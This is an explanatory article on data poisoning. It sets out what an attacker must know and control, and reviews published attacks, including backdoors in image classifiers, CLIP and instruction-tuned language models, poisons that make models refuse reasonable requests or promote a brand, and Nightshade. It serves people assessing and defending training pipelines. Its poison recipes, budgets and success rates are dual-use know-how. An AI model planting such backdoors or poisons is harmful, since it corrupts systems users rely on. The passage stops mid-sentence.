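# Data poisoning attacks on machine learning models: what the attacker must know, compute and control

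## What data poisoning is and what an assessment has to decide

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds samples to a training set, or alters samples already in it, so that a machine learning model trained on that set behaves as the attacker wants. Each added or altered sample is called a poison, and the model trained on the poisoned data is called the victim model. The attack is possible because few developers make all their own training data. Many organisations collect data from outside sources they cannot vouch for, because gathering and labelling their own takes so much time and money (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022, *Wild Patterns Reloaded*).

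### How training works

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, that turns an input such as an email into an output such as the label "spam". To train it, a developer needs a loss function, which measures how far the model's output lies from the correct one. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write training as the search for the function f that makes the total loss over the training set as small as possible:

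f* = argmin_f Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ its label and ℓ the loss. Training a neural network lowers the total loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The training program moves every weight a small step against its slope and repeats this over many batches of samples. Every sample adds a term to the sum and so has some effect on the weights, including a poison, whose effect the attacker chose.

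Barreno and colleagues also note that the usual justification for this procedure is stationarity, the assumption that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training set. An attacker who controls part of the training set can break that assumption on purpose.

Training from scratch starts from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from weights produced by an earlier run and adapts them to a narrower task, usually with much less data. Cinà and colleagues describe a version in which the user downloads a pretrained network, leaves its feature extractor unchanged and trains only a classifier on top. Developers of large language models divide training into pretraining, where the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, and post-training, where it is fine-tuned in later rounds on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*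 (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats each stage as a separate opportunity for poisoning. Anyone can publish a web page that might end up in a pretraining corpus, but the page will be a tiny fraction of that corpus, and its influence must survive all later training. A post-training set is far smaller, so a few samples have more influence, but an outsider may have no way to contribute to it.

### Where data poisoning begins and ends

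An attacker can also alter the inputs to a finished model, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. Security researchers call this evasion, and the altered input an adversarial example. Unlike evasion, poisoning changes the model's weights, so it can cause errors on inputs that the attacker never touches. A backdoor attack involves both training and later inputs, because it gives the model a behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is in the input. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training data and test inputs.

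A second boundary depends on who runs the training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker supplies data and the victim trains on it with the victim's own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the procedure, perhaps by substituting a different loss function, and delivers a finished model. Model poisoning also occurs in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model and a server merges their updates, some of which may be malicious.

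An attacker who runs the training can use as many poisons as the method needs, has no data filter to get past and knows every setting of the run. A data poisoner may have none of these advantages, so a high success rate for a model-poisoning attack is weak evidence of what tampering with data alone could do.

The literature often blurs the boundary between poisoning data and controlling training. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), its best-known backdoor paper, considers a user who outsources training to the cloud and gets back a network that an adversary has trained. The paper's threat model (its statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change) therefore gives the adversary control of the whole training run. NIST nonetheless calls BadNets the first backdoor poisoning attack, and Fendley and colleagues cite it as an example of handing poisoned data to a victim. These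 descriptions have some basis, because the attack adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels, which someone with access only to the data could also do.

### Three goals, and the labels on the poisons

In an untargeted attack, also called an indiscriminate or availability attack, the attacker wants to make the model worse in general. The classic example is from a 2008 paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, in which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Their "dictionary attack" uses emails that contain a very large vocabulary. Once the filter has learned from these emails as spam, it counts ordinary words as evidence of spam and starts to filter out legitimate messages. With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, the best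 practical version of the attack caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would be better off without it.

A targeted attack aims to cause an error on one chosen input, or a small set of them, and the attacker does not need to alter the input itself. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the customer's spam folder. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words that the bid is likely to contain, such as the names of the rival's products and staff. In a test with 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words in the target email was enough to change the filter's classification of 60% of targets.

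Gu and colleagues built a backdoored classifier of US street signs that labels stop signs as speed limit signs when they have a special sticker on them. Such a network performs as well on the user's own training and validation images as the best networks without a backdoor, so a user who checks its accuracy before deployment finds nothing wrong.

How easily a victim can notice the damage depends on the attacker's goal. NIST observes that untargeted attacks usually show up in routine performance metrics because they degrade those metrics so much. In an early defence from the SpamBayes study, the defender trains small filters with and without each new email and keeps the email out of the training set if it lowers accuracy too much. In a small trial, this caught every email from the untargeted dictionary attack without rejecting any ordinary spam. It could not identify emails aimed at a single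 future message, because those may not affect how the filter classifies any mail the defender already has.

A human checker can also catch poisons by their labels, for example when an attacker labels a picture of a dog "cat". In a clean-label attack, the poisons have labels that a human checker would accept as correct. This is realistic where attackers supply the samples and someone else labels them. NIST gives the example of malware classification, in which anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures or similar tools label it. At least for backdoors, clean-label attacks typically need more poisons than attacks that use wrong labels. The SpamBayes attacks were already clean-label in effect, because the attack emails went into the training set as spam and, as Nelson and colleagues remark, they really were spam.

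### From spam filters to optimisation

In 1993, before the practical attacks, Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied a learner that must reach a target error rate ε while an adversary controls a share β of the training examples. According to *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), they showed that the adversary can in general prevent the learner from succeeding once β ≥ ε/(1 + ε), which is about 4.8% of the data for a target error of 5%. This bound concerns what a learner can guarantee in the worst case. An attack on a real system might need a much larger share, or a much smaller one if its goal is narrower than raising the overall error.

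The first practical attacks were on security software that kept learning from hostile traffic. According to NIST, the earliest known attack was in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for internet worms. In the same period, Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok attacked Autograph, which identified infected machines by their scanning behaviour and then derived blocking rules from the traffic those machines sent. Their attacking machine scanned the network until Autograph marked it as infected, then sent packets resembling legitimate requests, so Autograph learned to block legitimate requests.

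Also in 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that classifies attacks along three axes and is the source of much later vocabulary. Attacks are causative if they influence the training data and exploratory if they only probe or exploit the finished model. Poisoning attacks are the causative ones. Attacks are also targeted or indiscriminate, with a continuous range in between. Finally, they violate either integrity, when something hostile gets through, or availability, when so many errors occur that the system becomes unusable. The longer 2010 version added a guideline for researchers, preferring to overestimate the attacker's abilities when they are uncertain, as is common practice in computer security.

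The attack on the SpamBayes spam filter required very little knowledge. NIST classifies it as a white-box attack, in which the adversary knows the training algorithm, the features, the data and the model, but in the original paper the attacker may know only which language the victim's email is in. Nelson and colleagues analysed the algorithm closely and found that adding a word to an attack email does not change the score of any other word, and that raising a word's score never makes a message look less like spam. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best by including every word possible. The analysis explains why this crude attack works, but an attacker does not need to repeat it to carry out the attack.

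*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) treated poisoning as an optimisation problem. It attacked a type of classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. To make the poison, the attacker copies a sample from one class and gives it the other class's label. The attacker then computes a gradient with respect to the poison's features, rather than the model's parameters as in training. This gradient gives the rate at which the victim model's loss on held-out data would change as those features change. The attacker moves the poison a small step in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the classifier with the moved poison in its training set, and repeats until the gain is negligible.

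Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they display, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run began with an unaltered but mislabelled image, and altering that image did considerably more harm than the wrong label alone. However, the training sets were tiny, and results varied a great deal between runs.

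The attacker in this experiment knew the learning algorithm and the exact training data. The paper calls knowledge of the data "generally, an unrealistic assumption", but defends it because a real attacker could substitute similar data and because full knowledge gives a worst-case analysis. This is a sound way to find the most damage an attack could do, but it doesn't show how close a real attacker could get. Computation is another obstacle. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli describe attacks of this family as two nested problems. The outer problem is choosing the poisons and the inner one is training the victim model, so the attacker has to retrain the classifier repeatedly. They consider the 2012 method of obtaining the gradient impractical for deep networks.

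The recorded incidents outside the laboratory look more like the spam attacks. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after release, because users had taught it to produce offensive statements. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter. NIST reports both cases but still considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world. It notes that both systems were vulnerable because they kept updating themselves on whatever people sent them.

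### The questions an assessor has to answer

Assessing whether a published attack threatens a particular training pipeline involves seven questions. They are best answered in order because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. For example, the third and fourth questions mostly don't apply to an attack that uses no gradients.

1. What does the attacker know, and what can the attacker change? The answer has to cover the training data, the labels, the training procedure and the inputs at test time.

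2. Does the attack need gradients? A person can write a dictionary email by hand. The 2012 attack requires crafting, which means computing the poisons by optimisation.

3. If it does, what do the gradients cost? The victim model often does not exist yet when the attacker has to act, so the attacker crafts poisons on a proxy model, a stand-in whose weights the attacker can read. The expense depends on the size of the proxy model and on how often the attacker must retrain it.

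4. Do the poisons transfer? Poisons made on the proxy model may do little to a victim model with another architecture, other data or other training settings.

5. How many poisons does the attack take? The limit on what the attacker may change is the poison budget, and the usual measure of the result is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the victim model does what the attacker wanted. The unit of counting deserves a look. When dictionary emails made up 2% of the messages in one SpamBayes test, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail together.

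6. Do the poisons get in? Content that an attacker places at a source may never reach the final training set, because the developer's crawler misses it or a filter removes it. The chance that it does arrive is its inclusion probability.

7. Does the effect last? Developers often go on training a model after the poisoned stage. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored sign detector for another task, the trigger still lowered accuracy by 25% on average.

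## Stating what the attacker knows and can change

A threat model is precise enough to test when an experimenter could build the attacker it describes, with exactly the knowledge and abilities that attacker has. "The attacker has partial access to an image classifier" is too vague. An experiment in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) provides enough detail for a testable version. The attacker knows that the victim will train a ResNet-34, a standard image network, but doesn't know its starting weights or the order in which it will see the training images. The attacker may alter 0.1% of those images, changing no pixel by more than 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, and may not change the labels. The attacker picks one photograph and a wrong label for it in advance, and succeeds if the trained model gives the photograph that label.

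Any clause of that statement might be false for a real pipeline, and an assessor can check each one separately. Much of the literature instead sums up the attacker's knowledge in a single label.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives the usual definitions. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run, such as the size of each step). A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, but may be able to send the model inputs and read its outputs. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, such as one who knows the architecture but not the weights, or who knows both but not the training data.

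The white-box definition for generative AI explicitly mentions weights, but the one for predictive models does not. This matters for poisoning because the victim model's weights are learned during the training run that the attacker is trying to influence.

Researchers use the labels much more loosely. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) use "white-box" in the strongest sense in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, which computes the worst damage that any attacker within given limits could do to a small model. Their attacker knows the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters, the starting weights, the order of the samples and the value of every weight at every training step.

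*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the difficulty of a targeted attack varies between targets. Its white-box attacker knows the clean training data, the architecture and the training scheme, and knows that the target will be in the test set. The paper does not list the model's weights as part of this knowledge. The experiments that train the victim model from scratch use eight different random initializations.

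*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor attack on image classifiers that requires even less knowledge. Its white-box attacker knows the architecture and the data distribution, which means having samples of the same kind as the victim's but not necessarily the victim's own. Geiping and colleagues use the term grey-box for their attacker, who knows only the architecture of the victim's model.

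The attacker whom Feng and colleagues call white-box knows roughly as much as the one whom Geiping and colleagues call grey-box, and far less than the white-box attacker of Sosnin and colleagues. Even the same attack can get different labels. Geiping and colleagues introduced gradient matching as a grey-box attack, but Xu and colleagues run it under their white-box assumption.

The meaning of "black-box" also varies between papers. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) noted in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* that one earlier black-box attacker knew every feature the victim model used, while another had only the raw data. In Feng and colleagues' work, the black-box attacker may not even know what task the victim model performs.

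A smaller problem is that papers use ε for different quantities. In Geiping et al. and Sosnin et al., ε is the largest change allowed to a sample, but in Xu et al. it is the poison budget, so "ε = 1%" in one paper and "ε = 8" in another measure different things.

### The FAIL framework

Suciu and colleagues proposed replacing the labels with four quantities that an experimenter can vary separately: features, algorithms, instances and leverage (FAIL).

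- Features are the attributes that a model takes as input, such as the permissions an Android app requests. The framework records the set of features that the attacker can read.
- The algorithm is the learning method that the attacker uses when designing poisons, which may differ from the victim's.
- Instances are the labelled samples that the attacker holds. They may be the victim's whole training set, a part of it, or other samples of the same kind.
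- Leverage is the set of features that the attacker can modify.

Shortfalls in the four dimensions hurt the attacker in different ways. If the attacker doesn't know some of the features or assumes the wrong algorithm, their own model approximates the victim model poorly. An attacker who lacks some of the victim's training instances may design poisons to exploit a gap that exists only in the attacker's data, and so overestimate how well the attack will work. Limited leverage restricts how far each poison can shift the victim model's decisions, so the attacker may need more poisons.

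The last dimension covers what the attacker can change, which the white-to-black scale leaves out. One of the systems that Suciu and colleagues rebuilt uses Twitter posts and public vulnerability databases to predict which software vulnerabilities will be exploited. An attacker can post on Twitter but cannot edit the databases. The attacker also cannot add samples to the training set, because each sample is a vulnerability that someone else has recorded. The attacker can therefore change only some features of some existing samples, however much they know about the model.

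Readers can also use the framework to audit a published attack. For each dimension, they check whether the paper specifies the attacker's limits and, if so, whether the attack was tested under those limits. A dimension that the paper never mentions is an implicit assumption. Suciu and colleagues give the example of an evasion attack whose designers specified what the attacker knew about the model but did not discuss knowledge of the features. The attack did not use the victim's training set, so knowledge of that set was irrelevant.

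Their experiments suggest why a single scale of knowledge cannot work, because "partial knowledge" could describe both an attacker who is badly hampered and one who is barely affected. Hiding 40% of the features from an attacker targeting an Android malware detector cut the success rate from 50% to 12%. But an attacker who had the wrong architecture for an image classifier did almost as well as one with full knowledge.

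FAIL has limits as a template for neural networks. Its algorithm dimension groups together the architecture, the training settings and the weights, though an attacker may know some of these and not others. The four dimensions also leave out the number of poisons, which is a separate constraint, and control over labels, which Suciu and colleagues assume the attacker lacks.

### The NIST taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy fills some of these gaps with a list of capabilities. For predictive models, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six:

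- control of training data, by inserting or modifying samples
- control of the model's parameters
- control of test data, meaning the inputs to the finished model
- a limit on labels, which marks attacks whose author cannot choose the labels of the poisons
- control of source code, including third-party libraries that the training program uses
- query access, the ability to send inputs and see predictions

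The taxonomy lists the capabilities each class of attack needs, which helps an assessor rule attacks out. Ordinary data poisoning needs control of training data. A clean-label attack also needs this, but works even when the attacker has limited control over labels. A backdoor attack needs control of both training and test data. Someone who can only supply data cannot carry out an attack that also needs control of parameters or source code.

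The list for generative models is shorter. It still includes control of training data, query access and control of the model, and it adds control of resources that the model reads while in use, such as web pages. Planting instructions in such a page does not poison the model, because it does not change the model's weights.

Unlike FAIL, the taxonomy has no quantities, so an attacker who can alter one sample and one who can alter half the training set both have "training data control". The two schemes are fairly compatible, and Vassilev and colleagues point to FAIL as a way to classify grey-box attacks. NIST published a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), on November 9, 2026, with comments due by December 18. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic systems, which are AI systems that take actions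 as well as produce answers.

### A checklist to use instead of the labels

An assessor can combine the two schemes and split the crowded "algorithm" dimension into its parts. Six entries describe what the attacker knows.

- Training data: does the attacker have all of it, some of it, similar samples, or nothing? The answer may be "all" for a public dataset. A company's private records may be hard even to imitate.
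- Architecture: does the attacker know the exact design, or only the general family?
- Starting weights: an outsider cannot predict the random start of a run from scratch, but a victim who fine-tunes may begin with a public model that the attacker can download too.
- Training procedure: this includes the loss function, the step size, the order of the samples and any random cropping or flipping of images. The attacker in the gradient-matching paper does not know the victim's procedure, so Geiping and colleagues apply random crops and flips of their own while crafting, to make poisons that survive the victim's.
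- Tokenizer: a language model receives text as a sequence of units called tokens, and the tokenizer is the program that does the splitting. If an attacker tunes a poison token by token with one tokenizer, a victim with another may split the same text differently. For other kinds of data, the corresponding entry is the set of features.
- Feedback: can the attacker query the victim model or watch how successive versions behave? A model that its developer trains once gives no feedback until it is too late to change the poisons.

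The remaining entries describe what the attacker can change.

- Samples: can the attacker add new ones, alter existing ones, or alter only some of their features?
- Labels: can the attacker choose them, and if not, who does?
- Size of changes: how far may a poison differ from the original sample?
- Poison budget: how many samples can the attacker change, and what share of the training set is that?
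- Test inputs: does the attack work on an input that the attacker never touches, or must someone add a trigger?

Sosnin and colleagues show how compactly a threat model can state the middle three of these. In their bounded setting, the attacker picks at most n training samples and changes each input x to x̃ and each label y to ỹ, subject to

‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε and ‖ỹ − y‖ ≤ ν

The first expression is the largest change to any single feature, and the second measures the change to the label. The attack is clean-label when ν = 0 and label flipping, in which the attacker changes only labels, when ε = 0. In the other setting, the attacker may replace up to n samples with arbitrary ones. Both settings assume that each poisoned sample takes the original's place in the training order, and the resulting guarantee is explicitly limited to one choice of starting weights and one ordering.

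Some assumptions about the attacker need to be tested by experiment. StingRay, an attack designed by Suciu and colleagues, gives benign Android apps some of the features of a malicious one and relies on antivirus software still labelling the altered apps benign. To test this, they submitted altered apps to VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus engines. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals still counted as benign, 89% kept the benign label. The assumption mostly held, but an assessor who relies on it should expect about one poison in nine to lose the benign label the attack needs.

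### White-box access to which model?

In many poisoning attacks, the attacker must compute gradients, which requires access to a model's weights. Papers and surveys often shorten this to "the attack requires white-box access", which is incomplete unless it specifies which model.

Gradient matching needs white-box access to a proxy model. Geiping and colleagues craft their poisons on a single network already trained on clean data, and the victim then trains a different network from a new random initialization. An attacker can get such a proxy without any leak from the victim, but needs a computer, suitable data and a reasonable guess at the victim's architecture.

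White-box access to the victim model is a much stronger assumption. It would normally require theft or an insider, and even an insider could not read the final weights in advance, because those weights depend on the poisoned data. Sosnin and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the starting weights and the sample order and writing the whole training run as one optimisation problem. This takes so much computation that they achieve exact results only for small, linear models.

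Fine-tuning falls between these cases. In one set of tests, Xu and colleagues freeze a pretrained network and train only a final layer on top. If the frozen network can be downloaded publicly, an outsider can read most of the victim model's weights before the victim starts training. The proxy and the victim model are then largely the same, even if the final layer is secret.

An assessor may dismiss a real threat because the company keeps its model's weights secret. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues write that optimisation-based attacks on availability may require white-box access to the model and its training data, but that the most popular method in grey-box settings is to craft poisons on a surrogate (a proxy model) and transfer them. An attacker without the weights can therefore still craft poisons, but has to depend on transfer, which can fail badly. When Suciu and colleagues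 gave their malware attacker only 20% of the features, the attack appeared to succeed 79% of the time on the attacker's own classifier but succeeded only 3% of the time on the victim's.

### Four attacks on the checklist

The table applies the checklist to StingRay in its malware experiments, to gradient matching, to the backdoor attack of Feng and colleagues, and to the worst-case attack of Sosnin and colleagues. "Not stated" means that the threat model does not specify that entry.

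| | Suciu and colleagues: StingRay | Geiping and colleagues: gradient matching | Feng and colleagues: backdoor | Sosnin and colleagues: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Varies from the victim's full set to separate samples of the same kind | The images to be altered; source of the proxy's training data not stated | A small set of similar samples; public or synthetic data in the black-box version | All |
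| Architecture | Known, or replaced by a similar method | Known | Known in the white-box version only | Known |
| Starting weights | Irrelevant to this type of classifier | Unknown | Not stated | Known, as are all later weights |
| Training procedure | Known or partly known | Unknown | Not stated | Known, including sample order |
| Tokenizer or features | 20%, 60% or all of the features | Image pixels | Image pixels | Known |
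| Feedback from the victim | None needed | None needed | Not stated | Every training step |
| Samples | Adds apps | Alters images | Adds images | Alters or replaces samples |
| Labels | No control | No control | Control in the dirty-label version only | Control in some settings |
| Size of changes | About 10 features per app | A fixed limit per pixel, such as 8 levels | A fixed limit per pixel | A fixed limit per feature, or none within the allowed input range |
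| Poison budget | Up to 425 apps, 0.5% of the training set | Usually under 1% | 0.01% or less | Up to n samples |
| Test inputs | Unchanged | Unchanged | Attacker adds the trigger | Changed only for backdoors |
| Model used for design | The attacker's own classifier | One trained proxy model | A pretrained proxy model | The victim's own training run |

Only the method in the last column requires knowledge of the victim model's weights, and it is a tool for certifying defences, so it deliberately assumes a worst-case attacker. Of the three practical designs, the backdoor attack has the smallest budget, but it is the only one that requires access to the model's inputs after deployment. That access may be easy to get if the system takes photographs from the public, but it might be the attack's hardest requirement if the system reads only from a company's own cameras.

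The budget row needs care because an attack that uses few poisons may still require control over when the model trains on them. Suciu and colleagues also ran StingRay on an image classifier with 50,000 training images and allowed at most 64 poisons. But they delivered the poisons by updating an already trained network in batches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or all 32 were poisons. Vassilev and colleagues describe StingRay as requiring control of a large fraction of the training set. That description fits the batches well but is hard to reconcile with 64 images in 50,000. An attacker who only uploads images to a website cannot make them arrive together at the end of training. Where a published attack depends on such timing, the assessor should list the timing under the training procedure as something the attacker controls.

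## Deciding whether the attack needs gradients at all

Many successful poisoning attacks require no gradients, so the attacker needs no white-box proxy model. Deep networks can fit almost any training data, so an attacker under no constraints can add the target photograph itself to the training set with the wrong label. Geiping and colleagues make this point when they introduce gradient matching, their method for attackers who cannot use hand-made poisons.

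Call the target input x′ and the output the attacker wants y′. If the attacker adds k copies of this pair, the victim's total loss becomes

Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + k · ℓ(f(x′), y′)

The attacker wants to make the last term small. The victim's training program computes that term's gradient and lowers the term along with the rest of the loss, so the attacker doesn't have to. This works for any architecture and any starting weights, as long as the network can fit the extra samples. Poisons crafted on a proxy model aren't guaranteed to work across architectures and starting weights.

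Gradients become useful, though not always necessary, when the attacker can't insert x′ with y′. The poisons may have to be correctly labelled or look unaltered, or the target behaviour may have to stay out of the data.

### Poisons that demonstrate the wanted behaviour

An attacker who wants a backdoor can't insert every future input, so the poisons have to be examples from which the model will generalise. Gu and colleagues used images that they had marked and relabelled. They tested all 90 ways of turning one handwritten digit into another. In the least successful case, the retrained network gave the attacker's label to all but 0.09% of marked images. Their stop-sign attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

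These poisons required no optimisation. But for some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size to get training to converge, and an attacker who only supplies data could not change those settings.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data and has no control over training. The attacker wants a face recognition system, trained on about 600,000 images, to mistake an intruder for someone with access to a building. Five poisons, all close to a single picture and labelled as the authorised person, were enough to make the system accept similar pictures. About 50 poisons that shared a pattern gave a success rate above 90% on new images with that pattern.

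The patterns were hard to notice, so a trigger can be inconspicuous without being made with gradients. Someone checking the data carefully could still notice that the photograph had the wrong name. Chen and colleagues had in mind an insider, or an intruder who compromises one member of the data collection team. For that attacker, getting access is probably harder than making the poisons.

This obstacle is much smaller for models that learn from captioned web images, because nobody reviews the captions. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) attacks CLIP, a type of model with one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training makes an image's embedding similar to its caption's. A user can then classify a picture by comparing its embedding with those of descriptions such as "a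 photo of a cat".

The attacker pairs the target image with captions that mention the wrong class. Carlini and Terzis found these captions by searching the training set for that class's name. The model can fit a poisoned pair by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's towards the image's. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions with the same image, so that it is easier for the model to move one image embedding than every caption embedding. This required an understanding of how CLIP trains, but no access to any model's weights.

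With three poisons among 3 million training pairs, the model put the target image in the attacker's chosen class 40% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes. With 15 poisons among 15 million, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. For a backdoor, the attacker adds a patch to many different images and gives them captions for the chosen class. With 0.01% of the 3 million pairs poisoned, about 300 images, the backdoor succeeded 50% of the time. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower accuracy on ordinary images. Carlini and Terzis write that the attack required "no new technical ideas", and later researchers have used the same method. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023), which presents a defence for CLIP models, builds its test poisons from training-set captions, as do several studies it cites.

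Carlini and Terzis used about 10,000 GPU hours for their backdoor experiments, training 32 models for each setting to measure how often the attack works. An attacker would not need that much compute, but may still want to test the poisons by training a model on them and checking its outputs. Fendley and colleagues note that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test poisons on it. Such testing does not affect whether the attacker needs gradients to design the poisons.

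### Correct labels and plausible text

Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning of a language model on example instructions and answers, offers a test of the first constraint. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model judge any text positively if it contained a chosen phrase. The existing methods with the best results computed higher-order gradients, which was impractical for models of over 10 billion parameters. Wan and colleagues instead asked which samples would work best against a very simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. With a "positive" label on the sample, the gradient for the trigger phrase's weight w_T is

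∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + exp(Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ))

where x_T is the number of times the phrase appears and the sum is the classifier's score for the whole text. The gradient is large if the phrase appears often in a text that otherwise seems negative. To find such texts, Wan and colleagues scored each candidate x in existing datasets:

φ(x) = Norm(count(x)) − Norm(p(positive | x))

Norm rescales each quantity to between 0 and 1. The attacker trains a proxy language model to get the probability, but needs only the model's outputs. Wan and colleagues call the method gradient-free, which is accurate for the neural network. The only gradient involved is the one they derived by hand for the simple classifier.

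With 100 mislabeled poisons, roughly 2% of a training set of only about 5,000 samples, the victim model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase, across thirteen tasks that the attacker had not poisoned. The clean-label version used positive texts that the proxy model classified as negative, after those whose original labels were wrong had been removed by hand. The misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 of these poisons and 77.6% with 400. Using correct labels weakened the attack and increased the number of poisons it needed, but the attacker still did not need gradients.

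An attacker who mislabels the poisoned samples may not even need the proxy model's outputs. In a separate comparison, Wan and colleagues replaced the samples chosen by score with random ones. The attack's success rate rose from 69.2% to 83.8% on sentiment tasks but fell from 70.7% to 37.7% on toxic language detection. Scoring mainly helped the poison's effect spread to a wider range of tasks.

An attacker can also have another language model write the poisons. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) presents AutoPoison, which prompts a commercial chat model to answer ordinary instructions from a public dataset in the way the attacker wants, then pairs each original instruction with its new answer. The attacker has no access to the victim model and aims to make it mention a brand or refuse reasonable requests. Poisons made up 1% to 10% of the fine-tuning data.

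The study compared AutoPoison, which uses a chat model to write poisoned answers, with a simpler method that inserts a fixed phrase into existing answers or replaces them with a stock refusal. Both worked better as the share of poisoned examples grew. The chat model's main advantage was that its answers were more plausible. On a score of how well an answer fits its question, the stock refusals got 0.04, AutoPoison's refusals 0.59 and the original answers 0.62. An attacker whose poisoned examples have to get past a reader may therefore need plausible text rather than gradients.

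Hand-made text is still common in research on larger models. In a 2025 experiment, about 250 poisoned documents built without gradients were enough to backdoor language models during pretraining.

### Disguising a wrong label

Images are harder to disguise by hand, because a person can see that a picture of a cat does not match a caption about a dog. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on text-to-image models that is also available as a tool for people who want to deter developers from training on their pictures. The paper observes that although such a model may train on billions of images, far fewer relate to any one subject. An attacker can therefore target a single subject, for example by making the model produce a cat when asked for a dog.

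Shan and colleagues first tried mismatched pictures and captions, with no optimisation. This worked, but took 500 to 1,000 poisons. The optimised version needed about 100. It starts with a real picture x of a dog, captioned correctly, and an "anchor" picture a of a cat. The attacker then looks for a slight change δ that solves

min_δ D(F(x + δ), F(a)), subject to |δ| < p

F is an image encoder whose weights the attacker can read, D is the distance between two encoded images, and p limits how visible the change may be. A person still sees a dog, but the encoder produces nearly the same numbers as for a cat. Many text-to-image models learn from these encoded images rather than from the pixels, so a victim model with a similar encoder in effect receives a cat with a dog's caption. Ordinary training then teaches it the wrong association, as with any other mislabelled sample.

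Nightshade needs gradients only of the encoder's output with respect to the pixels, and public encoders can serve as the proxy. The attacker doesn't have to simulate the victim's training, so each image takes an average of 94 seconds. But the comparison with the hand-made version does not show how much of the reduction in the number of poisons is due to gradients, because the optimised poisons also benefit from their anchors. These are typical pictures of the new subject, made with an image generator, so they push the victim model in a more consistent direction than an assortment of real photographs would.

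Shan and colleagues measured success on models that they had poisoned themselves. A developer who screens the data is much harder to attack. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) correctly flagged 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any clean ones, and could also remove the perturbation. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed learns the characteristics of the perturbations from publicly available poisoned examples. Anyone can make more of these with the released Nightshade tool. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise found that Nightshade's changes at its recommended settings are visually subtle but consistently detectable.

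If LightShed's miss rate of 0.02% held in practice, an attacker would have to submit about 500,000 images to get 100 past it. Producing them at 94 seconds each would take one graphics processor around 18 months.

A developer can also change the encoder. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes one that is less sensitive to small changes in an image. The paper tests it against Nightshade by fine-tuning a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, on 10,000 images, varying the share that was poisoned, and presents the results as evidence of robustness.

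Nightshade is therefore a plausible threat to developers who train on scraped images without screening them, but a weak one to those who run a current detector. The hand-made version contains no perturbations, so a perturbation detector would not catch it, and the developer needs to check whether captions match their images.

### Keeping the behaviour out of the data

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) appears to show that an attacker can do without gradients even under the third constraint, which seems the most likely to require them because the attacker cannot demonstrate the behaviour at all. The attack poisons datasets for reasoning models, in which each sample consists of a question, a reasoning trace (the written steps towards an answer) and a final answer. The attacker changes only the traces, so the final answers remain correct, and none of the questions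 concern the attacker's target topic.

The attacker knows that people will fine-tune models on the dataset, but not which models or with what settings. The attack has three steps:

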